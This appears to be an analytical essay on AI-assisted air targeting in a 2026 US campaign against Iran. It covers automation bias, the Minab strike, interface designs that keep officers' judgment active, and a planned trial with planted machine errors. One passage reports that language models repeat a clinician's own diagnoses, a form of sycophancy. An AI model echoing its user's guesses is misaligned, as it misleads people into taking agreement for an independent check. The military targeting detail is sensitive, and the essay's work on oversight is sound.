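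The clearest benefit came from a tool that helped crews avoid being hit. Lieutenant General Michael Conley, head of Air Force Special Operations Command, described it to senators in May. Top Secret intelligence about threats used to take 20 to 30 minutes to reach a cockpit or a drone's ground station because people first had to convert it to a lower classification. From the first day of the war, nine people used AI "bots" to convert it in two or three seconds. *AI tool has 'saved a lot of aircraft' in Epic Fury* (Seck, 2026) quotes Conley as saying he has data to indicate this.

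He did not present the data. Seck reports that hostile fire had brought down two US aircraft over Iran by then, an F-15E and an A-10, but the number of losses doesn't show how many the warnings prevented. The claim is still believable because the mechanism is simple. A drone flying at 300 kilometers an hour covers 125 kilometers in 25 minutes, easily enough to bring it within range of a missile battery analysts already know about.

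The saved time also went directly to the people making the decision. A crew that learns of a battery 25 minutes earlier has 25 more minutes to choose another route, and it isn't given six times as many batteries to avoid as a result. A false warning usually leads to a detour. The main danger is probably that a bot will release a detail that reveals a secret source, or remove a detail the crew needed.

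Conley's tool is one of the examples in The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran*, a November 2026 analysis by Lieutenant Colonel Patricia Brennan, an Air Force officer on a fellowship there. Brennan accepts that AI sped up the campaign and that the speed was valuable, but argues that the military now has to rethink the human's role. She says analysts must know when to question a machine's recommendation, because the harm from a wrong one can extend well beyond the strike to the operation or the strategy behind it.

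This requires people to do more than approve or reject what appears on a screen. Lieutenant Colonel Matthew Fecteau worries in Global Security Review that reviewers increasingly check whether the model's reasoning is coherent instead of challenging it. He wants doctrine to give human judgment precedence. Brennan's proposal seems more useful, because precedence doesn't help an officer who has no reason to doubt what she sees. At Minab the recommendation matched a record that was wrong. To question it, a reviewer would have needed to know that Maven wasn't checking the age of the intelligence, and to have a few minutes to check it herself.

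### When saved time reaches the decision

Whether the time saved is spent on deliberation depends mostly on the organization. A former naval intelligence officer who now studies military technology writes in Georgia Tech's *US Military Leans Into AI for Attack on Iran* (2026) that digital systems are only as good as the organizations that use them.

Spending the saved time on deliberation requires keeping the people whose work the software doesn't do. Before the war, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut staff by about 90 percent on most of the Pentagon's teams for reducing civilian harm. Central Command's team went from ten people to one. Ten people sharing 1,000 targets over three 12-hour days would have had about 22 minutes for each target, while one person would have had about two. No one on the team reviewed the Minab site, partly because planners had left the team out. Officials told Bloomberg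 it is unclear whether such a review would have raised doubts about the site. But the team's job was to map the civilians around a target, and the hours Maven saved on target lists did not go to that work.

Output targets can use up the saved time even when staffing is generous. Vision of Humanity, a website on peace research, describes an objective of 1,000 tactical decisions an hour, or one every 3.6 seconds. It suggests that Cooper confirmed the US military had reached this rate, but he said only that AI had cut some processes from hours or days to seconds. If 20 people shared the work, each would have 72 seconds per decision. That is enough for some decisions, but an officer who takes longer over a doubtful building falls behind.

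Counting strikes is a poor way to judge targeting, because an officer who spends 20 minutes finding out that a building is a school adds nothing to the count. Feldstein thinks the military paid too much attention to how many targets it had struck. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the State and Defense Departments on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is that nobody checks the results afterwards. In his experience, civilian deaths often came from unchallenged false assumptions, and AI that merely copies current tasks can make such errors faster. An air force that doesn't investigate what its strikes hit can't tell whether faster approvals are worse, and it will probably go on rewarding the number of strikes.

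The commander sets the pace, and a fast assault doesn't necessarily require a fast review. Planners hoped to paralyze Iran's military before it could respond, which is a serious reason to strike 1,000 targets in one day but not to verify them in a few days. Staff can review fixed sites for months, update the images in the last week and still strike all the sites at once. If the political order comes late, the commander has to choose between starting later, striking fewer targets and checking less. If he doesn't choose, the staff will probably check less, because nobody outside the headquarters will notice. Nilza Amaral of Chatham House, quoted in the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*, warns that people may rely too much on the system and fail to double-check it. They are more likely to do so when they are behind schedule.

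Finally, an officer who doubts a target needs the right to delay striking it. Houston Cantwell could wait over the Afghan town because nobody required him to drop a bomb within 15 minutes. An officer with a list of 1,000 targets needs to be able to set one aside without proving that it is a school or explaining a missed quota. Holding back ten for a day would delay 1 percent of the strikes.

Waiting that day does much more harm with some targets than with others. A launcher that is about to fire can kill people while she makes up her mind, and warships can leave a naval base once the war has started, but a building will still be there the next day. In the case of the building in Minab, a recent satellite image alone would probably have shown her the playground.

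## Design choices that protect judgment, and how to test them

Commanders decide how many targets an officer has to review, while engineers decide what she sees first, how much evidence appears beside it, and how many clicks she needs to reject a recommendation. These choices affect how likely she is to catch the machine's mistakes.

The table lists eight design choices. Most of the evidence for them comes from experiments with clinicians, pilots and students, and nobody appears to have published a test of any of them on battle managers using the current tools.

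| Design choice | Cost in time | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Show the situation instead of an instruction when errors are costly | The officer works out the action herself | Moderate, with recent results on both sides |
| Ask for her view before showing the machine's | Seconds for an identification, up to an hour for a plan | Moderate, but she may also resist correct advice |
| Attach source, age and contrary evidence | A few seconds if the display is compact | Mixed |
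| Show uncertainty and warn about untested conditions | Little reading, but more cases to check | Mixed |
| Offer a few different options | Saves time | Weak |
| Slow the interface only at irreversible steps | Under a minute per strike | Mixed for such pauses in general, weak for where to put them |
| Make rejection as easy as acceptance | Almost none | Weak |
| Train on the tool's known failures | Hours of training | Suggestive |

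### Showing the situation or naming the action

A status display describes the situation, such as "vehicle stopped 80 meters from a farmhouse," while a command display names an action, such as "strike with aircraft B." An officer can follow a command without looking at the evidence, so she is less likely to notice when it is wrong.

*Supporting decision making and action selection under time pressure and uncertainty* compared status and command displays in a flight simulator. Twenty-seven pilots each flew 20 approaches during which they ran into icing. Nine had no decision aid, nine had a status display and nine had a command display. Both displays helped when they were accurate. When they were inaccurate, pilots using them did worse than pilots with no aid, and the command display did more harm than the status display. Each group was small, but the result agrees with Rovira and colleagues'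 targeting experiment.

Two recent experiments support giving recommendations. In one, *To Recommend or Not to Recommend*, Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues (2025) asked 35 doctors and other clinicians to decide, under time pressure, whether simulated injured children needed a blood transfusion or neurosurgery. The AI's recommendations were right 75 percent of the time. When participants saw both a recommendation and a summary of the patient's information, the odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times as high as with no AI. The summary alone produced no clear improvement, and neither display slowed people down. But the difference between the two displays could be due to chance, and the recommendations appeared only at the end of each case, when many participants had already decided.

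The other task is closer to matching aircraft to targets. In *Deciphering Automation Transparency* (Gegoff, Tatasciore and colleagues, 2025), 142 students chose the better of two uncrewed vehicles for each of 120 missions. The software recommended the right vehicle 82.5 percent of the time. Students were right 85 percent of the time without recommendations and 89 percent with them, so students using the software were more accurate than either the students or the software alone. They also decided about a second faster with recommendations. But the recommendations made them slightly worse at noticing when the system's information was wrong (93 percent correct, down from 94).

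Removing recommendations everywhere would therefore be a mistake. An officer can safely accept a suggested tanker if a later fuel check will catch an error. But when she must decide whether a truck is a launcher, and a wrong answer could kill a family, the icing result is a good reason to show her the evidence without an instruction.

### Whose answer comes first

If an officer enters "fuel truck" before seeing the machine's label of "launcher," she can compare the two. If she sees the machine's label first, she may never form her own view. *Independent judgment before viewing generative AI recommendations reduces susceptibility to misleading advice* tested having people judge first in a randomized experiment with trainee teachers, and found that it made them less easily misled by the AI. It also warns that people may become committed to their first answer and reject better advice.

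Both effects appear in Mastrianni and colleagues' data, where clinicians who had already chosen an answer when the recommendation appeared usually kept it, whether it was right or wrong. When their answer was right and the recommendation was wrong, they kept their answer 29 times and abandoned it twice. When their answer was wrong and the recommendation was correct, they kept their answer 51 times and changed it 15 times.

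The protection is also incomplete. In *Clinician Assessment of Laryngeal Disease with Auditory AI before Laryngoscopy* (2026), clinicians judged each case without AI and later again with the model's answer. The model did more good than harm overall. When it was right, 94 of 536 judgments changed from wrong to right and 15 from right to wrong. When it was wrong, five of 264 judgments changed from wrong to right, but 28, about one in ten, changed from right to wrong even though the clinician had already recorded the correct judgment.

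Time pressure makes this worse. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) measured how far pathologists moved from their own first assessment toward the AI's. On average they moved about halfway, and the AI's advice influenced them more when time was short.

The order may also matter less than these results suggest. *Human-AI Co-reasoning for Clinical Diagnosis with Evidence-Integrated Language Agent* (2026) found that specialists who used AI while reasoning did about as well as those who saw its input afterwards, and sometimes better. Mastrianni and colleagues describe an experiment by Swaroop and colleagues in which non-experts under time pressure answered faster, with similar accuracy, when the AI's advice came first.

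In air targeting, it makes sense to have people identify the target before they see the software's answer, but not to have them plan the strike first. Looking at an image and choosing "launcher," "other vehicle" or "can't tell" might take 20 seconds. Planning a strike by hand would take most of an hour, judging by Captain Sochia's account, and would use up the time the tool is meant to save.

The officer's answer should also stay hidden from the software until the software has produced its own. *From Tool to Teammate*, a randomized trial of AI in diagnosis, compared the AI's output with the clinician's three initial diagnoses in a sample of 58 cases. The output included all three 48 percent of the time when the AI gave a second opinion, but 3 percent of the time when it gave the first. If a language model repeats an officer's guess, she might mistake it for an independent opinion. *Sycophancy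 in Large Language Models in Oral and Maxillofacial Radiology* suggests recording both judgments independently before sharing either, but presents this as an idea that still needs testing.

### Source, age and contrary evidence

If the screen shows a label's source and age, reviewers can see when the label rests on an old record, as it did at Minab. The screen should also show the best reason to doubt the label, such as a second sensor that detected no missile.

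But explanations don't always help. *AI Watchdog* (2026) reviews research showing that they can make people more willing to accept wrong recommendations. Across five studies with 731 participants, explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI took less effort than doing the task without it. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2025 review to argue that simplistic or mentally demanding explanations can encourage misplaced trust, especially among people who know little about AI.

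So the explanation should make the label quick to check, for example by linking to the clearest four seconds of video so the officer can look for a hose. A paragraph about how the model weighed the truck's length and shape sounds convincing but gives her nothing to verify.

The layout of a display affects how long decisions take. In Gegoff and colleagues' experiment, students took 17.8 seconds to reach a correct decision with extra information about the software's calculations, compared with 14.2 seconds without it. But they were faster with the more detailed of the two displays (15.7 seconds against 19.9), which used simple symbols to show what had gone into each score. The extra information improved accuracy only when students also got a recommendation, perhaps because it helped them check the recommendation.

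A detector that mistakes a rolled hose for a missile can't list the hose as a reason to doubt the label, so some of the contrary evidence has to come from elsewhere, such as another sensor, the no-strike list or an analyst.

### Confidence scores and silence

A confidence score is calibrated if it matches how often the tool is right, so that about nine in ten cues marked "90 percent" are correct. General Simpson's target recognizer was right about a quarter of the time when it reported that confidence. To check calibration, testers can group a few hundred cues by score and count the correct ones in each group. They need to repeat this for different sensors, angles and seasons. If the tool is used in a combination of these that nobody has tested, the screen should replace the score with a warning, because a score based on other conditions could mislead the officer.

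Even good confidence scores may not change what people do. *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use* used a similar vehicle-selection task and found that showing the software's confidence improved neither accuracy nor speed. However, it notes that graded alarms had helped in earlier experiments where people had a second task at the same time, which is more like work in an air operations center.

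Showing uncertainty can also replace one kind of error with another. In *Effect of Uncertainty-Aware AI Models on Pharmacists’ Reaction Time and Decision-Making*, pharmacists sometimes relied too much on an AI that did not show its uncertainty. When the AI showed it, they were more likely to reject correctly filled prescriptions that the AI had advised them to accept. For an officer, the equivalent would be dismissing real launchers that the AI had flagged.

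Another option is to withhold doubtful answers. Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025), in *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, tested this with 259 clinicians, who decided which of three treatments to give simulated patients with acute respiratory failure. Some clinicians saw all the AI's predictions, while others saw a message that the model "defers to you" in place of the wrong ones. The table covers only decisions where the AI's prediction was probably wrong.

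| | No AI | Prediction shown | Prediction withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct treatment decisions | 62% | 50% | 55% |
| Treated when treatment was not needed | 40% | 55% | 41% |
| Did not treat when treatment was needed | 31% | 41% | 42% |

Withholding the predictions eliminated the extra unnecessary treatments but not the extra missed ones. Clinicians seem to have taken a missing prediction as a sign that nothing was wrong, even though they had first ticked a box confirming that it did not mean this. The test also favored withholding, because the researchers used the known diagnoses to withhold every wrong prediction, which no tool in the field could do.

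If the software has not assessed a building and so shows no civilian warning, a targeting officer might likewise conclude that no civilians are there. A clearer message may not prevent this, since the clinicians had a clear one. It would be safer for the software to put the building in an analyst's queue and hold the strike until someone has looked at it.

### Options, pauses and refusals

In DASH 2, some tools produced about 300 options per problem. An officer is better off with three that differ in ways the commander cares about, such as striking now with a large bomb, striking later with a smaller one, or continuing to watch. Software can group the options by consequence and show the best of each group, with the rest one click away. If every option depends on the truck being a launcher, the screen should state that assumption at the top.

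The main argument for grouping the options is that nobody has time to read 300 of them. *More Isn't Always Better* (2026) examines a related problem, the pressure to conform when several AIs advise the same person, but not long lists of plans. Grouping also gives more influence to whoever chooses the groups. If engineers group only by speed and cost, the plan that protects the farmhouse may still be hard to find.

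Designers can also make an officer stop and think before she accepts a recommendation. Researchers call such steps cognitive forcing functions, and medicine and aviation have long used them, such as checklists and time-outs. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) describes earlier work in which asking people why the AI might be wrong reduced over-reliance. The steps that worked best were often the ones people found most frustrating. However, *AI Watchdog* cites a study of 373 people judging the risk of psychiatric violence, in which three different forcing steps did not reduce bias from AI recommendations.

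It is therefore best to use pauses only before actions that can't be undone, such as strikes, and not before ones staff can reverse, such as pointing a camera at a truck. If an officer takes 40 actions an hour and each has a 45-second pause, the pauses take up half the hour. If two of those actions are strikes and only they have a pause, she loses 90 seconds.

Lowrance and colleagues proposed basing such checks partly on the AI's confidence, but had not yet tested the idea. The harm a mistake could do is a better reason to pause, because it doesn't depend on whether the detector's confidence is accurate.

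A tool can also stay silent unless it finds a serious problem with the person's own decision. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (2025) studied a tool like this in real clinics, where it marked the most serious problems in red. Over time, the clinicians who used it seemed to learn from it and make fewer such mistakes in the first place. A targeting version could let an officer plan a strike herself and interrupt her only if the weapon's blast would reach the farmhouse. She would keep practicing her planning, though the tool would save her less time.

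Refusing a recommendation should take no more effort than accepting it. If approval takes one click and refusal requires a written explanation to a colonel, a tired officer will tend to approve. The software that Air & Space Forces Magazine describes already lets users confirm or reject each sign of civilians. A third button, "can't tell," could request another look.

The evidence for adding a button to refuse the AI's recommendation is mostly opinion. Some of Mastrianni and colleagues' participants worried that overriding the AI could cause distrust in their team or legal trouble, and one surgical trainee expected to be more afraid to contradict it in real life. But the button would be easy to add. Refusing shouldn't be easier than accepting, though, because people can also reject a correct identification, as the crew of the *Vincennes* did.

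### Training on the tool's failures

A political declaration on military AI, quoted in Kahn and colleagues' cadet study, calls for training personnel to understand what their systems can and can't do. Nearly 60 countries had endorsed it by October 2024. Such training is probably most useful when it is specific to the tool. An officer who has seen 30 of a detector's mistakes, including some with fuel trucks with rolled hoses and launchers under snow, knows what to look for. Pathologists said in interviews cited by the pharmacist study that knowing a colleague's strengths and weaknesses helps them weigh a second opinion, and that they needed the same familiarity with an AI.

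Jabbour and colleagues' results offer some support. Clinicians who had used decision-support tools before returned to their unaided accuracy when the AI withheld its wrong predictions. Clinicians new to such tools recovered only 3 of the 12 percentage points they had lost. But the experienced group was also older and included more physicians, so experience with AI may not explain the difference.

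Lowrance and colleagues want analysts to save the detector's false alarms and missed targets so that engineers can retrain it. Instructors could use the same files to train officers, though they would have to update the lessons whenever a vendor replaced the software.

### One truck, two interfaces

Suppose a drone films a truck parked 80 meters from a farmhouse at dusk, with something long and round on its bed. The detector labels the truck "launcher, 88 percent." An armed aircraft is nine minutes away, and if the label is right, the truck will fire in 12 minutes.

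One interface shows the machine's label, a recommended aircraft and weapon, and a button marked "Approve." The officer checks the fuel, the route and the no-strike list, finds nothing wrong, and approves after a minute. The other interface takes her four minutes. It first shows her the two clearest images, with their times and the position of the farmhouse, and asks her to identify the truck. After she answers, it shows the label, a warning that nobody has tested the detector at this camera angle, and the options, which include waiting.

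| | Recommends a strike | Asks for identification first |
|---|---|---|
| The truck is a launcher | The bomb lands after 10 minutes, before the launch | The bomb lands after 13 minutes, too late |
| The truck carries fuel | She has checked the plan but may not have looked at the truck | She may notice the hose and call off the strike |

The recommending interface fails when the label is wrong, because everything she checked was correct except the identification. The evidence-first interface can fail through delay, as in the table, or through her own mistakes. In poor light she might, like the machine, mistake the hose for a missile, and the matching label would then make her more certain, even though both identifications rested on the same misleading shape. Or she might call a real launcher a fuel truck and keep that answer when the correct label appears, as the clinicians did in 51 of 66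 cases.

Much of the delay is avoidable. Sending the aircraft toward the truck is reversible, so the software can recommend it immediately and let the officer approve it with one click. She then has about nine minutes to study the images while the aircraft flies. The interface waits until she is about to authorize the weapon before it pauses and asks her to identify the truck. The drawback is that the aircraft may have left another target for nothing.

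### A trial with planted errors

Testers could compare three arrangements on the same simulated cases: officers alone, the tool alone, and officers with the tool. They would randomly assign crews to work with or without the tool, and nobody would see the same case twice. To find out which of the two interfaces works better, they would add another group of crews.

Testers need to know the right answer to each case and make sure the tool gets some of them wrong. *Dopamine Beta Hydroxylase Genotype Identifies Individuals Less Susceptible to Bias* was a study of genetic differences, but its procedure is a useful model. After practice, participants chose how to engage enemy targets 50 times without help, then 50 times with recommendations that were always right. They then completed 200 trials in which 40 of the recommendations were wrong. The earlier correct advice gave people a chance to start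 trusting the software. Without it, a test would measure how people treat an unfamiliar tool, when they are probably most careful.

The planted errors should resemble the tool's real ones. For the ship-navigation experiments in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, researchers made the machine's advice wrong more often in difficult cases because they expected real tools to do the same. For targeting, the best source would be mistakes the detector has made on recorded imagery. The set should include launchers the tool did not cue, out-of-date site records, correctly labeled trucks with unmarked people nearby, and infrared weapons proposed under cloud.

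The main measure would be how often officers decide correctly when the tool is wrong, with and without its help. These cases can't show whether the officers' review is worthwhile overall, because the tool alone gets all of them wrong by definition. Testers also need to count how often officers reject the tool's output when it is right, which *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) calls under-reliance.

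*Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) points out that when a person's first answer matches the advice, researchers can't tell whether she relied on it. They can avoid this problem by recording first answers and looking only at cases where the first answer and the advice differ. But asking for a first answer is itself one of the design choices, so it would change the interface under test. The main comparison should therefore be between crews with and without the tool.

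People also change their minds for reasons unrelated to the advice. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians changed 46 correct diagnoses to wrong ones after seeing the AI's answer, even though that answer was correct in 33 of those cases. If testers use first answers, they should give some crews a second look without advice to measure how often people change their minds anyway.

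Testing should start with identification, because testers can score it more reliably than strike plans. In the primary-care study, agreement between two physician raters was only 0.22 to 0.29 for the four kinds of error, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Judges of strike plans should work separately, without knowing which plans came from software.

### How many errors are enough

Suppose officers working alone are right in 50 percent of the cases the tool gets wrong, and the tool lowers this to 20 percent, as in the earlier accuracy model. For an 80 percent chance of detecting that drop at the usual 5 percent significance level, the number of machine-wrong cases in each group must be

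*n* = [1.96√(2 × 0.35 × 0.65) + 0.84√(0.5 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.8)]² ÷ (0.5 − 0.2)² ≈ 39,

where 0.35 is the average of the two rates. If the tool is wrong 10 percent of the time, testers would need about 390 ordinary cases to collect 39 errors. Smaller losses take far more.

| Officer's accuracy when the tool is wrong | Machine-wrong cases per group | Ordinary cases at a 10% error rate |
|---|---|---|
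| Falls from 50% to 20% | 39 | 390 |
| Falls from 50% to 30% | 93 | 930 |
| Falls from 50% to 40% | 388 | 3,880 |

A trial with 20 problems, about the size of DASH 2, would contain roughly two such errors. An officer who catches half of all errors would miss both in a quarter of such trials, so one trial would be a poor measure of her ability to catch them.

These numbers are correct only if every case is independent, but members of a crew share habits. If each crew faces ten planted errors and results within a crew have a correlation of 0.1, each group needs 1 + 9 × 0.1 = 1.9 times as many errors, or about 74. With four errors per crew, the factor is 1.3, and each group needs 51 errors, or 13 crews.

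Using many crews also lets testers keep the error rate realistic. They could reach 39 errors sooner by making the tool wrong half the time, but officers would notice and start checking everything. With four errors in 40 cases, each crew would see a 10 percent error rate and, at two minutes per identification, finish in 80 minutes. Crews without a tool could skip most of the ordinary cases, since they have no software to learn to trust.

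The Air Force may not be able to gather thirteen crews per group in one two-week sprint, but it could pool results from several sprints, as long as the tool didn't change between them. Its sprints already have the simulations and the operators.

Before the trial, the Air Force should write down how large a loss it would accept, just as Jabbour and colleagues registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance. Otherwise it will be tempted to accept whatever loss the trial finds. It should also be cautious if the trial finds no difference. With 39 cases per group where the machine is wrong, that result would make a 30-point loss unlikely, but the trial would probably miss a ten-point loss.
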